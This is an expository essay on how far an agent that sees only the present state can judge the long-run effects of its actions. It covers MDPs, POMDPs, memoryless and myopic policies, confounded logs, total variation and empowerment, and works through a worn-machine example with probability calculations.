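# Judging the long-run consequences of actions from the present state alone

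## States, observations and what it means to see only the present

Many decisions do most of their good or harm long after they are made. Operations research, control theory and artificial intelligence treat such decisions as sequential. An agent (a person, firm, controller or program) acts, its environment changes, partly because of the action and partly by chance, and then the agent acts again. An action does long-run good or harm by changing the odds of what happens later. How well an agent can judge that change depends on what it senses when it chooses and what other information it has.

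For example, a factory machine can be sound, worn or stopped. Each day the operator runs it hard or gently. Running it hard earns more that day but makes a sound machine more likely to be worn the next day. A worn machine is more likely to stop than a sound one, and a stopped machine earns nothing. The control panel's only light shows whether the machine is running or stopped, so a worn machine looks the same as a sound one.

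Real maintenance departments have this problem. Cassandra, in *A Survey of POMDP Applications*, lists machine maintenance among the earliest uses of the mathematics of hidden conditions, with papers going back to 1968. He points out that one can always take the machine apart and look, but that this takes time and staff and halts production, and the cheapest inspections are usually the least thorough. The output is also an imperfect guide, since a machine in good order sometimes makes a faulty part. *Analytical Solution to a Partially Observable Machine Maintenance Problem with Obvious Failures* treats nearly the same machine, with two working conditions that look the same from outside and a failure that is obvious. Its decision maker can pay for an inspection, which reveals the condition, or replace the machine before it fails, whereas the operator in the simplest version of the example can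 do neither.

### The basic terms

The *state* is everything about the environment at one moment that affects what happens next. For the machine, this is whether it is sound, worn or stopped. An *observation* is what the agent's sensors deliver at one moment, here the reading of the light. Wear affects what a hard day's running will do even if nobody can see it, but the operator can base a choice only on what the operator sees or remembers. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) includes this asymmetry in its general model of planning and illustrates it with an office robot that collects mail. In the mailroom, the robot's sensor misses waiting mail 8% of the time and reports mail that is not there 5% of the time. Anywhere else, it always reports "no mail". An observation can therefore fail to reveal the state because of noise, or because different states produce the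 same reading, which is known as aliasing. The machine's light has no noise, so its only defect is aliasing.

An *action* is what the agent does at one step, and a *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions from what it observes or remembers. "Run hard whenever the light reads running" is a policy. So is "run gently for a week after every hard day", but the operator has to remember the past week to follow it.

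The *transition model* gives the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and the action. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write T(s, a, s′) for the probability of ending in state s′ after taking action a in state s. For a sound machine run hard for a day, there are three such probabilities, one for each condition the machine may be in tomorrow, and they sum to one. These probabilities usually include the effects of outside events as well as those of the agent's action. Boutilier and colleagues include mail that arrives while the robot is walking down the hall, and the machine's probabilities could likewise include wear from a bad batch of raw material. The transition model therefore predicts what will happen if the operator runs the machine hard, including changes that running it hard doesn't cause.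 An agent may have the exact model, its own approximation (a *world model*), or neither.

A *reward* is a number for how good a step is, here the day's earnings. The *horizon* is how many steps ahead consequences count. It can change what is sensible: an operator who must hand the machine back on Friday evening has every reason to run it hard on Friday, whatever was right on Monday. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step into the future reduces the weight of a reward, so that a series of rewards is worth

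r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten days later counts for about a third of its full value, and one fifty days later for about half of one percent. *Decision Processes*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, shows that the discounted total of present and future rewards is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest single reward, or ten times when γ is 0.9. Discounting can represent the chance that the process will end, rather than impatience. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum when the process has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at every step. Someone still has to choose γ, and for slow harms that choice can determine the answer in advance. Boutilier and colleagues advise checking that discounting suits the problem at all.

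*Long-run value* puts these pieces together. It is the expected sum of present and later rewards from a state under a given policy, usually discounted. Kaelbling and colleagues define it by a recursion:

V(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

Here a is the action that the policy prescribes in state s, R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of today's state is today's reward plus the discounted average value of tomorrow's possible states, weighted by their probabilities.

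The long-run harm of an action depends as much on the agent's policy as on the state, so it can't be defined without some assumption about what the agent does next. An operator who plans to run the machine hard every day will soon wear it out anyway, so a gentle day today saves him little. If he plans to run it gently from tomorrow on, a hard day today may end what would have been a long period in good condition. *Planning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of the same textbook, makes the general point with medical tests, some of which hurt the patient but are useful because of the later actions they make possible.

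### The Markov property

The word "state" carries a condition. Given the current state and action, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the next state:

Pr(next state | current state, current action, everything earlier) = Pr(next state | current state, current action)

Under the *Markov property*, if a machine is worn today and the operator runs it hard, the chance that it stops is the same whether the wear set in yesterday or a month ago.

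Boutilier and colleagues point out that the Markov property belongs to the model, not to the system itself. If old wear on a machine is worse than new wear, a model with a single "worn" state lacks the property, but the modeller can restore it by splitting "worn" into "newly worn" and "long worn". The same repair works whenever the next step depends on some limited number of earlier states, though it makes the set of states larger and requires more computation. For the property to hold, the modeller must include in the state whatever part of the past still makes a difference.

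Marlos Machado warns students in his lecture slides on the Markov property that a Markov state may lack useful information, as long as it has not lost any from the history. The operator would find it very useful to know whether tomorrow's raw material will be bad, but if neither the machine's condition nor its history gives any hint of this, the state is still Markov.

The most important fact for judging long-run consequences is that the Markov property holds for the state but generally not for the observation. Two machines may both show a "running" light, though one was overhauled yesterday and the other has run hard for three months. Anyone who knew these histories would expect the second machine to stop sooner. The past therefore adds a good deal to a prediction based only on the light, but would add nothing to one based on each machine's true condition.

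People confuse observations with states in practice as well as in speech. Most of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its behaviour from the rewards it receives, assumes that the agent senses the full state. One can still give such a method raw sensor readings as if they were states. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan report some evidence that this works on particular problems, but they reject the general hope that performance will decline only gently as more of the state is hidden.

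### Four agents behind one phrase

"An agent that observes only the present state" could describe four different operators. The recursion for long-run value helps distinguish them, because three of them each lack or ignore a different part of it.

| Case | What the agent senses | Transition model | Memory | Rewards that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the full state | known | none | present and later |
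| 2 | the full state | not known | none, beyond what it has learned | present and later |
| 3 | part of the state | known or not | none | present and later |
| 4 | all or part of the state | known or not | any | only the present or next step |

In case 1, the operator can see the machine's wear through a glass casing and has a handbook with all the transition probabilities. Seeing only the present here means just that he doesn't know what happened in the past. This is the standard setting of a *Markov decision process*, in which, according to Kaelbling and colleagues, there may be a great deal of uncertainty about what an action will do but never any about the current state.

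In Case 2, the machine still has its glass casing, but the operator no longer has the handbook. He can see that the machine is worn but has no figures for what wear leads to, so T is missing from the formula. The phrase "observes only the present" doesn't specify whether he is new to the machine or has run it for twenty years, and that could matter a lot. Singh and colleagues analyse a learning method called TD(0), which estimates long-run values from experience without needing the transition probabilities. An agent trained that way may keep no record of any particular day, but its estimates come from thousands of them, so it can observe only the present when it chooses and still use what it learned earlier.

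The operator in case 3 sees the light but has no logbook. Even if he knows the whole handbook, he cannot tell which page applies, because he cannot observe s. With a memory he could work out how probable each condition is (a *belief state*), but he has only the current reading. Researchers call this setting a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, and they call a policy that uses only the latest observation *memoryless*.

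Definitions of "memoryless" differ slightly. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) lets the rule for choosing actions change from one time step to the next, so the agent can make use of elapsed time. Singh and colleagues don't allow this, because they count keeping track of elapsed time as a form of memory. Knowing the elapsed time is useful when operating a machine that wears with use. So is a sticker on the casing with the date of the last overhaul, but reading the sticker counts as observing the present under either definition. How much a memoryless agent lacks therefore depends partly on whether its environment contains records of the past.

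*Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* gives practical reasons for building an agent that acts only on its current observation, even though the resulting policies are suboptimal. Policies that use the whole history become unmanageable as time goes on, and those that use belief states become unmanageable as the number of states grows. A policy that uses only the current observation is simple to implement and behaves predictably.

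Case 4 is about what the agent cares about rather than what it knows. The operator may have the glass casing, the handbook and a full logbook, but give no weight to anything beyond today's earnings, or beyond tomorrow's. In the formula, this means a γ of 0 or a very short horizon. *Agent Design Space* notes that an agent that looks only one step ahead is usually called "greedy" or "myopic".

*Decision Processes* gives an example in which Sam's better choice depends on how many weekends count, even though his information and the probabilities stay the same. Each weekend he chooses between partying and relaxing. When he is sick, partying gives a reward of 2 and a 10% chance of being healthy the next weekend, while relaxing gives a reward of 0 and a 50% chance. If only the current weekend counts, Sam parties. If the next weekend also counts, with a discount factor of 0.8, relaxing is worth 4.8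 and partying 4.24. Over an unlimited future, relaxing is worth 23.81 and partying 22.0.

The cases can overlap. The learners that Singh and colleagues study have neither the full state nor the transition model, so they fall under both case 2 and case 3. Many practical systems probably do too.

The claim that an agent which observes only the present state cannot assess long-term harm or benefit means something different in each of the four cases, so each version needs its own test. For example, an argument based on invisible wear doesn't apply to an operator who can see the wear through a glass casing, and an argument based on short-sightedness doesn't apply to one who cares about next year. In case 4, even "cannot" is doubtful, because the agent may be able to work out a consequence but give it no weight.

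### Assessing consequences and acting well

To *assess* the consequences of an action is to estimate or compare them, for instance to judge that a hard day today makes a stoppage this month twice as likely, or just that it is the worse choice over the year. To *act well* is to choose actions with high long-run value, and an agent can do this without assessing their consequences.

Suppose an engineer fits the machine with a governor that limits its speed. The governor protects the machine for years without assessing the future, because the engineer has already done that. *Designing Agents* separates the computation used to design an agent from the computation the agent itself does before or while it acts. Boutilier and colleagues likewise allow for an agent that deliberates on its own and for a policy that somebody works out in advance and programs into a device. *Memoryless Policy Iteration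 for Episodic POMDPs* takes the second approach. Its algorithm uses a full model of the environment to improve the policy, and produces a table with an action for each observation at each time step. A device that follows the table may do quite well over the long run without containing any estimate of long-run consequences.

*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes that when an agent sees the full state, there is always a memoryless policy whose long-run expected reward is at least as high as that of any other policy. For the machine, such a policy has three lines, one for each state. This result is about how well an agent can act on the present state alone, and it leaves open whether the agent could predict what its actions will lead to and where the three lines came from.

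An agent can also assess its actions well and get a bad outcome, or assess them badly and get a good one. Bruda (2023) notes in *A quick overview of intelligent agents* that a rational agent need not be successful, clairvoyant or omniscient. An operator may judge the odds correctly and run the machine gently, yet the machine may still stop the next morning. Another may run it hard for a year out of ignorance without it stopping. One good or bad outcome is therefore weak evidence about an agent's judgement. Even a long run of good outcomes does not show whether the agent or its designer did the judging.

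## How an action changes the probabilities of later states

To assess a hard day's running, the operator has to compare its likely consequences with those of a gentle day. He can leave rewards out at first, because the comparison needs only the states, the actions and the transition model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, call these three together a *controlled Markov process*, a Markov decision process without a reward function or discount factor.

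The machine's transition model is small enough to write out in full:

| Today | Action | Sound tomorrow | Worn tomorrow | Stopped tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | hard | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Sound | gentle | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Worn | either | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Stopped | either | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nobody repairs this machine, so wear and stoppage are both permanent. The operator's choice matters only while the machine is sound.

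### From one day to many

Suppose the operator runs a sound machine hard today and gently from tomorrow on, and wants to know the chance that it has stopped after three days. The operator multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends with the machine stopped, then adds the results. The machine can wear on the first day and stop on the second, with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. It can wear on the first day, stay worn on the second and stop on the third, with probability 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.042. Or it can stay sound on the first day, wear on the second and stop on the third, with probability 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0048. The total is 0.1068, or about 10.7%.

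Listing paths soon becomes hopeless, but nobody has to do it. The operator can carry forward just the three probabilities for the current day and update them:

Pr(state s′ on day k + 1) = Σ Pr(state s on day k) × T(s, a, s′)

The sum runs over all states s, and a is the action the policy prescribes in s. Boutilier and colleagues store the transition probabilities as one square matrix for each action, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. If the sequence of actions is fixed, one multiplies the row of starting probabilities by the matrix for each day's action in turn to find the probabilities of later states. This works because of the Markov property. Richens and colleagues note that one-step predictions are therefore enough to predict how a Markov environment will develop under any policy.

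### The effect of one hard day

The 10.7% depends on gentle running on the second and third days. Like long-run harm, the effect of running hard today requires a stated later policy. It also requires a stated alternative for today. *Decision Processes* builds the first requirement into its notation, in which Qπ(s, a) is the expected value of doing a in state s and then following policy π. The same convention works for probabilities. The effect of action a rather than b on the chance of some state after k days is

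Pr(state on day k | a today, then π) − Pr(state on day k | b today, then π)

With a as a hard day, b as a gentle day and π as gentle running, the chances that an initially sound machine has stopped are:

| Days | Hard first day | Gentle first day | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 6.0% | 0.6% | 5.4 |
| 3 | 10.7% | 1.6% | 9.1 |
| 10 | 28.0% | 12.7% | 15.3 |
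| 30 | 52.3% | 41.6% | 10.7 |
| 101 | 88.6% | 86.1% | 2.6 |

(The differences come from the unrounded figures.)

After one day there is no difference, because a machine in good condition has to wear before it can stop. The difference then grows until day ten, and most of it is gone after 101 days. Someone who checked for harm the next morning or three months later would therefore find little or none.

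The explanation is that the hard day moves 18 points of probability from "sound" to "worn". The difference on day k is therefore 0.18 times the gap between a worn machine's chance of stopping within the remaining k − 1 days and a sound machine's. For gentle running this comes to

0.193 × (0.98ᵏ⁻¹ − 0.7ᵏ⁻¹)

The effect grows at first because the second term shrinks quickly as worn machines stop, then fades as sound machines wear out too and the first term slowly shrinks. "Stopped" is what Boutilier and colleagues call an *absorbing state*, one that the process never leaves. It is the only one here, so every machine eventually stops, whatever the operator does on the first day.

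An effect can fade without the lost running time being recovered. Adding the differences over all days gives the average running time lost, which is nine days. Converting that into a loss of value would require the rewards and the discount factor. Some effects never fade. If a buyer might turn up on any day and take away a running machine, "sold" would be a second absorbing state. Some machines that would have been sold after a gentle day would stop first after a hard one, and that difference would be permanent.

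The effect depends heavily on the later policy. If the operator also runs the machine hard on every later day, today's choice still makes no difference after one day and makes a 5.4-point difference after two. But the difference then peaks at 9.2 points on day five and falls to 5.1 by day ten. Running the machine hard on the first day now reduces its average running time by 0.9 days instead of nine.

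Whether an action counts as harmful or protective also depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose the operator could leave the machine idle for a day with no risk of wear, and would run it gently afterwards in any case. A gentle day raises the chance of a stoppage by day ten by 1.7 percentage points compared with an idle day, but lowers it by 15.3 points compared with a hard day. Choosing a baseline for harm raises further difficulties.

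### Why other people's records can mislead

So far the transition probabilities have come from a handbook. An operator without one might try to estimate them from a log of what other operators did. This is risky because the actions in a log have probabilities of their own, and somebody had reasons for choosing them. Boutilier and colleagues write Pr(next state | state, action) as if it were an ordinary conditional probability, but they point out that it isn't one, because their model contains no probability for the action. The notation stands for a separate distribution for each action the agent might take.

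Suppose a factory has a hundred machines with the light on, half of them worn, and an experienced operator can hear the wear. He runs the unworn machines hard and the worn ones gently, but the log contains only the state of the light and the action he took. By the next day, none of the machines he ran hard has stopped, while about 30% of those he ran gently have. A newcomer who trusted the log would wrongly conclude that running machines hard prevents them from stopping.

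If the newcomer instead tossed a coin to decide how to run each machine, each group would contain about as many worn machines as sound ones. About 15% of each group would stop by the next day. After a second day, with every machine run gently, the expected figures would be 28.5% for the machines that had run hard and 25.8% for the others, which is the opposite of the pattern in the log.

Statisticians call the wear in this story an *unobserved confounder*, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome but is missing from the data. The newcomer needs the probabilities under *intervention*, where he sets the action himself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the usual notation, P(Y | do(X = x)), which stands for the distribution of Y when someone sets X to x from outside the process. X then no longer depends on whatever normally determines it, while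 the rest of the process stays the same.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a clinic's records make the worse of two treatments look better. If every patient received treatment 0, the youngest 40% would recover. If every patient received treatment 1, a smaller share would recover. The example doesn't specify that share, but suppose it is the youngest 30%. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Nobody in the oldest fifth recovers on either treatment, so the recorded recovery rate is 0% for treatment 0 and 37.5% for treatment 1.

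Transition probabilities can be wrong in the same way. In an inventory example from Bareinboim and colleagues, hidden operating errors affect both the manager's decision to restock and the next day's stock. In the records, an empty store whose manager orders nothing has a 10% chance of being full the next day. If an agent imposes "order nothing" on an empty store, the chance is 82%. The probabilities differ because the manager orders nothing for an empty store only on days without an error, while the agent also does so on days with one.

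Bareinboim and colleagues describe a simple ordering policy that earns 8.2 in the long run with a discount factor of 0.9, but estimating its value from the recorded rewards would give 1. This shows how large the mistake can be, although the example is artificial because errors occur on nine days out of ten and can fill an empty store.

An agent can avoid this bias by acting for itself, as long as it chooses by chance or by a rule that uses only what it records. The alternative is to record everything that influenced the earlier decisions and adjust for it. Zhang and Bareinboim (2016), in *Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders*, call this a strong requirement, because one would have to know all those influences in advance. In their example, a physician's decisions about a drug depend partly on the patient's mood and wealth, which also affect the patient's health but are not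 in the hospital's database.

Zhang and Bareinboim also found that randomising loses useful information. In their simulation of this clinic, standard learning algorithms that experimented with the drug did no better than choosing at random, and the physician's own policy did worse than random. Randomising removed the bias, but it also ignored the physician's inclination, which was a clue to the unrecorded mood and wealth. They therefore had the algorithm note what the physician was about to do before it chose an action, and it then outperformed the standard algorithms. The newcomer to the factory could likewise learn which machines were worn by asking the experienced operator how he would run each one, even if the newcomer then did something else.

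An agent that knows the true transition probabilities may still lack information because part of the state is hidden. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) treats this as a separate problem from bias in the estimates. The hidden-state problem disappears if the hidden factor at each step doesn't depend on the previous state, action or hidden factor. A patient's mood might nearly meet that condition, but wear doesn't, because a machine that is worn today will still be worn tomorrow unless it stops. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses a model that fits the machine better, with a hidden context that can persist and respond to the agent's actions.

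### How far an action moves the future

The table of stoppages follows the probability of a single state. The *total variation distance* compares two distributions over all the states at once. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|

The distance between p and q is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no state is possible under both. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to any event. If the distance between two futures on day ten is 0.15, the probability of any event defined by the state on that day differs by at most 15 percentage points between them.

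One day after the choice, the probabilities that the machine is sound, worn or stopped are 0.8, 0.2 and 0 if the operator ran it hard, and 0.98, 0.02 and 0 if he ran it gently. The distance between these two distributions is 0.18. If he runs the machine gently afterwards, the distance falls to 0.176 on day two and 0.153 on day ten. By this measure the effect of the choice is largest at the start and shrinks from then on, whereas its effect on the chance of a stoppage starts at zero and grows for ten days.

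Both are correct. From the second day on, the two futures follow the same transition probabilities, so machines in the same state have the same prospects, whatever happened on the first day. The total variation distance therefore can't grow. It could if the later policy depended on the first action, for instance if the operator kept a logbook and ran a machine differently after a hard day. The light, however, shows only whether the machine has stopped. The distance between the two distributions of its readings is 0 on day one and 0.153 on day ten. The hard day caused wear immediately, but its effect on the light's readings took ten days to peak.

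Total variation is a limited measure of consequences because it ignores how much a change matters. Moving 18 points of probability from "sound" to "worn" counts the same as moving 18 points from "painted green" to "painted blue". It also ignores how similar two states are. If one policy always leaves the casing at 40.0 degrees and another at 40.1, and the model treats these as different states, the distance is 1, the maximum.

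### Empowerment

Total variation compares two particular courses of action. One can also ask how much difference an agent's actions could make from a given state, taking all of its options together. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of this because they wanted something more general than a utility function that someone has to design and adjust for each case. They treat the link from the agent's actions to what happens later as a communication channel and measure its capacity:

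Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ), starting from state s

Here I is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which knowing the n actions reduces uncertainty about the state n steps later. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the action sequences at random, so empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a property of the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions. If nothing in the environment is random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps, so eight reachable states give three bits.

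A sound machine gives its operator only about 0.07 bits of empowerment one day ahead, because it will most likely stay sound whichever action he takes. A worn or stopped machine gives him none, since his choice no longer changes anything. Running the machine hard for a day lowers the chance that he will have any influence tomorrow from 98% to 80%, so an operator who tried to preserve his empowerment would run it gently. Some versions of empowerment, such as the one in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), count only the future that the agent can sense. Even a sound machine then gives him no empowerment one day ahead, because the light will be on tomorrow either way.

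Longer horizons require much more computation. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) enumerates every action sequence, and the number of sequences equals the number of actions raised to the power n, the length of the horizon. With two actions, there are about a thousand sequences for ten days and a billion for thirty.

The horizon also affects which states count as powerful. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calculates empowerment in a simulated grid of two rooms joined by a door. Empowerment was highest at the door and in the middle of each room with a discount factor of 0.5, but only around the door with 0.95, which gives a longer horizon.

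Empowerment doesn't measure whether the reachable states are good. Some researchers have hoped that this wouldn't matter much, since an agent with many options should be well placed for whatever it later wants. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this for environments with a finite number of states. They assume that every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, centred on zero, and that the agent can pick its best learned behaviour once it knows the rewards. On average, the agent will then earn at least an amount proportional to the mutual information. This is only a minimum, so a state with more empowerment doesn't necessarily have a higher average reward. In one of their examples, an agent can reliably reach either of two end states from one starting point. From another, it can aim for any of three but often ends up in the wrong one. The first starting point has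 more empowerment but a lower average reward.

The guarantee also depends on having no idea which states will matter. Ji and colleagues show that if rewards vary mainly among states that the agent can hardly control, its empowerment can be as large as one likes while its ability to earn rewards is close to zero. This seems to me the normal case

 in practice, since an operator knows from the start that a running machine is better than a stopped one.

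A dial on the control panel that sets the casing lamp to one of eight colours would add three bits of empowerment, more than forty times what a sound machine gives one day ahead. An assistant told to maximise the operator's empowerment would therefore prefer a worn machine with the dial to a sound machine without it. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove more generally, in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, that an assistant maximising a person's empowerment can choose an interface with broad influence over things irrelevant to every goal the person might have, and reject one that would let the person attain all of those goals.

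Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure that does refer to goals. It combines the probabilities that a person would attain each goal in a list, if they pursued it, into one score. A high score guarantees a certain minimum of empowerment, but high empowerment does not guarantee any minimum score. They also simulated random one-step environments that excluded the extreme cases used in their proofs. The two measures were still correlated, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

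## What the present observation leaves out

So far the operator has known the transition probabilities from a handbook, and he has known that the machine was sound on the first day. The control panel shows neither fact. In case 2, he sees the full state but doesn't know the transition probabilities. In case 3, he sees only the light and doesn't know whether the machine was sound on the first day.

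### A snapshot does not show the direction of change

An environment has three states, A, B and C, arranged in a ring, and it moves to the next state at every step. In one world it moves clockwise, from A to B to C and back to A, and in another it moves anticlockwise, from A to C to B. The agent sees the state perfectly but doesn't know which world it is in, so this is an instance of case 2.

Suppose the environment starts in each state with probability 1/3. In the clockwise world, the probability of B at the next step equals the probability of A now, which is 1/3. The same reasoning applies to C and A, so each state still has probability 1/3 after any number of steps. The same is true in the anticlockwise world. An agent that looks once and sees A learns nothing about the direction, because A was equally likely in both worlds. Looking once at a thousand such rings wouldn't help, since about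 a third would be in each state in either world.

The two worlds nevertheless have opposite futures. If B brings a reward and C an equal loss, an agent that sees A should let the ring turn in one world and stop it, if it can, in the other. If the agent thinks the two worlds are equally likely, its expected reward from letting the ring turn is zero, and thinking harder about the snapshot won't change that estimate.

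Two successive observations are enough to tell the worlds apart, because B always follows A in the clockwise world and never does in the other. Pairs of observations also help when the ring is noisy. Suppose it moves in its usual direction with probability 0.8 and the opposite way with probability 0.2. Single observations still show each state a third of the time, but a move from A to B is four times as likely in the clockwise world. An agent that starts with even odds gives the clockwise world a probability of 80% after seeing that move, and 94% after seeing a second clockwise move.

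Once the agent has learned or been told the direction, it needs only the present state for prediction. The proof assumes that the agent knows nothing about where the ring started. If it knows that the ring was at A one step ago, observing B now is enough to infer the direction, but it is then using a fact about the past as well as the present observation.

Biologists have this problem when they study how cells develop. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the activity of genes in thousands of individual cells, but it destroys the cells, so nobody can measure the same one twice. A tissue usually contains cells at many stages, and researchers try to reconstruct a typical cell's path from the stages they find. Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018), in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*, asked how much such data can reveal. They start from an accounting equation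 for the number of cells in each small region of possible cell states:

∂c/∂t = −∇(cv) + Rc

The snapshot gives the density of cells, c, but not their average velocity through the space of states, v, or the net rate, R, at which cells appear or disappear through division, death and migration.

Weinreb and colleagues give four reasons why c doesn't determine the dynamics. Different assumptions about where cells enter and leave the tissue can lead to different conclusions about which way they develop. A net flow in one direction may be a steady stream or the small difference between large flows in opposite directions. Cells may also circulate, and any circulation that brings as many cells into each region as it takes out leaves c unchanged, as in the ring. Finally, cells with the same measured gene activity may differ in something unmeasured, such as their place in the tissue, and so have different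 futures.

Getting a single answer requires assuming that the measurements capture everything relevant to a cell's future and that cells don't cycle through states. It also requires knowing the rates at which cells enter and leave, how random their behaviour is, and how fast the whole population is changing. Weinreb and colleagues built a method on these assumptions and tested it on simulated cells that could develop into either of two types. With the correct rates and 200 cells, its estimates of each cell's chances correlated with the true ones at 0.96. When the rates and the randomness were wrong by up to a factor of five, the correlation could fall to about 0.77. In another simulation, cells oscillated before committing to a type, and the method gave no indication of which type the oscillating cells favoured.

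The method's predictions for 3,803 real blood-forming cells from mice had a correlation of 0.91 with laboratory tests of what such cells become. This figure excludes one group on which the method disagreed with the original test, though more recent studies support the method's prediction for that group. But the researchers had taken the entry and exit rates from earlier literature, and had chosen the range for the randomness so that the number of uncommitted cells matched published figures. The snapshot gave good predictions in combination with what biologists had already learned by watching cells change.

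Later experiments supplied some of the missing information directly. Weinreb's *Inference of high-dimensional dynamics/Single-cell lineage tracing* describes using DNA barcodes to follow the descendants of single cells as they develop, which does for cells roughly what a second look does for the ring. Klein's *Lineage and state dynamics in stem cell differentiation* reports that tests with such lineage data found evidence of hidden variables, and that inference from snapshots succeeded in some cases and failed in others. An agent that wants to judge its own actions faces a further obstacle, because paths inferred from snapshots don't predict how cells will respond when someone interferes with them, according to the review *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming*.

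### One light, two conditions

Suppose the operator has the handbook again but can see only the light, as in case 3. Yesterday he had two sound machines and ran one hard and the other gently. This morning both lights read "running". The machine that ran hard is worn with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.02. A worn machine has a 0.3 chance of stopping by the next day, so the chances of a stoppage by tomorrow are 0.06 and 0.006. The operator can work out this tenfold difference only if he remembers how he ran each machine yesterday.

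He could use an average for all machines whose lights are on, but that average depends on how people have been running them. If everyone runs the machines gently for a long time, the worn share of running machines settles at 1/15, and 2% of them stop each day. If everyone runs them hard, the worn share settles at 2/3 and 20% stop each day. *State-Free Deterministic Policies* (Kaelbling, 1996) describes the general problem. An agent can record how often one observation follows another and compute the best policy from those figures, but the figures change when it adopts the new policy. A factory that ran its machines gently, saw few stoppages and therefore decided to run them hard would see stoppages rise within weeks.

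An agent with a memory can do better by keeping a belief state, written b, which gives the probability b(s) of each possible current state s. After it takes action a and then observes o, its new belief is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum over all states s uses the transition model to project the old belief one step forward. O(o | s′) is the probability of observing o in state s′, so multiplying by it reduces the weight of states in which o is unlikely. Pr(o | b, a) is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

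For example, the machine that ran hard yesterday has a 0.8 probability of being sound and a 0.2 probability of being worn. After a gentle day, the probabilities are 0.784 for sound, 0.156 for worn and 0.06 for stopped. If the light is still on the next morning, the operator rules out "stopped" and divides the other two by 0.94, which puts the probability of wear at 0.166. This is lower than 0.2 because a worn machine might well have stopped by then. After seven gentle days with the light on, the probability is down to about 0.08. An operator who keeps track therefore learns about wear from the light each morning, even though its reading stays the same.

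If the light had gone off that morning instead, he would have known that the machine was already worn the day before, since a machine in good condition can't stop overnight. Boutilier and colleagues' account of planning allows a later state to be evidence about an earlier one, even though it can't influence it.

The belief state is sufficient for prediction because of the Markov property. The past affects the future only through the current state, so an agent that doesn't know the state needs its history only to work out how probable each state is. For any later event and any plan of action,

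Pr(event | history, plan) = Σ b(s) Pr(event | s, plan)

Two operators with different logbooks but the same belief should therefore make the same predictions. The update formula also uses only the old belief, the last action and the new observation, so the operator can throw the logbook away. For this machine, he only has to keep one number, the probability of wear.

However, an agent that doesn't know the transition model T can't use this formula to calculate its belief state. Singh and colleagues object that methods for estimating the state make strong assumptions, often including that the number of states is known, and that anything the agent learns about control before its estimates are accurate enough is wasted.

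### The cost of acting on the latest observation alone

Singh and colleagues use a very small example to show how much an agent can lose by ignoring its history. There are two states that look the same and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A earns R and moves the environment to the second state, while B loses R and changes nothing. In the second state, B earns R and moves it back, while A loses R and changes nothing. With R at 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the long-run totals are:

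| Policy | Total |
|---|---|
| Choose the right action for the true state | 10 |
| Alternate A and B, starting with the wrong one | 8 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0 |
| Always choose the same action, starting where it pays | −8 |

An agent that always chooses A earns 1 once, then gets stuck in the second state and loses 1 at every step after that. An agent that chooses by coin toss does better because it rarely stays stuck for long. An agent that alternates between the two actions does nearly as well as one that sees the state, and it only has to remember its last action.

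Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can lose an agent an arbitrarily large amount of reward. They get this result by making R larger, which would enlarge any loss, so the loss as a share of the worst possible loss is more informative. With these rewards, the worst possible loss is 20, the difference between winning and losing at every step, and the agent that always repeats the same action loses 18.

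Hidden states also make it harder to define the best policy. When the state is visible, at least one policy is best from every starting point. Singh and colleagues describe a case in which two different situations lead to states that look the same but need opposite actions, so any policy that does better from one situation does worse from the other. They suggest ranking policies by average reward per step, though they admit that their definition of an optimal policy is somewhat arbitrary.

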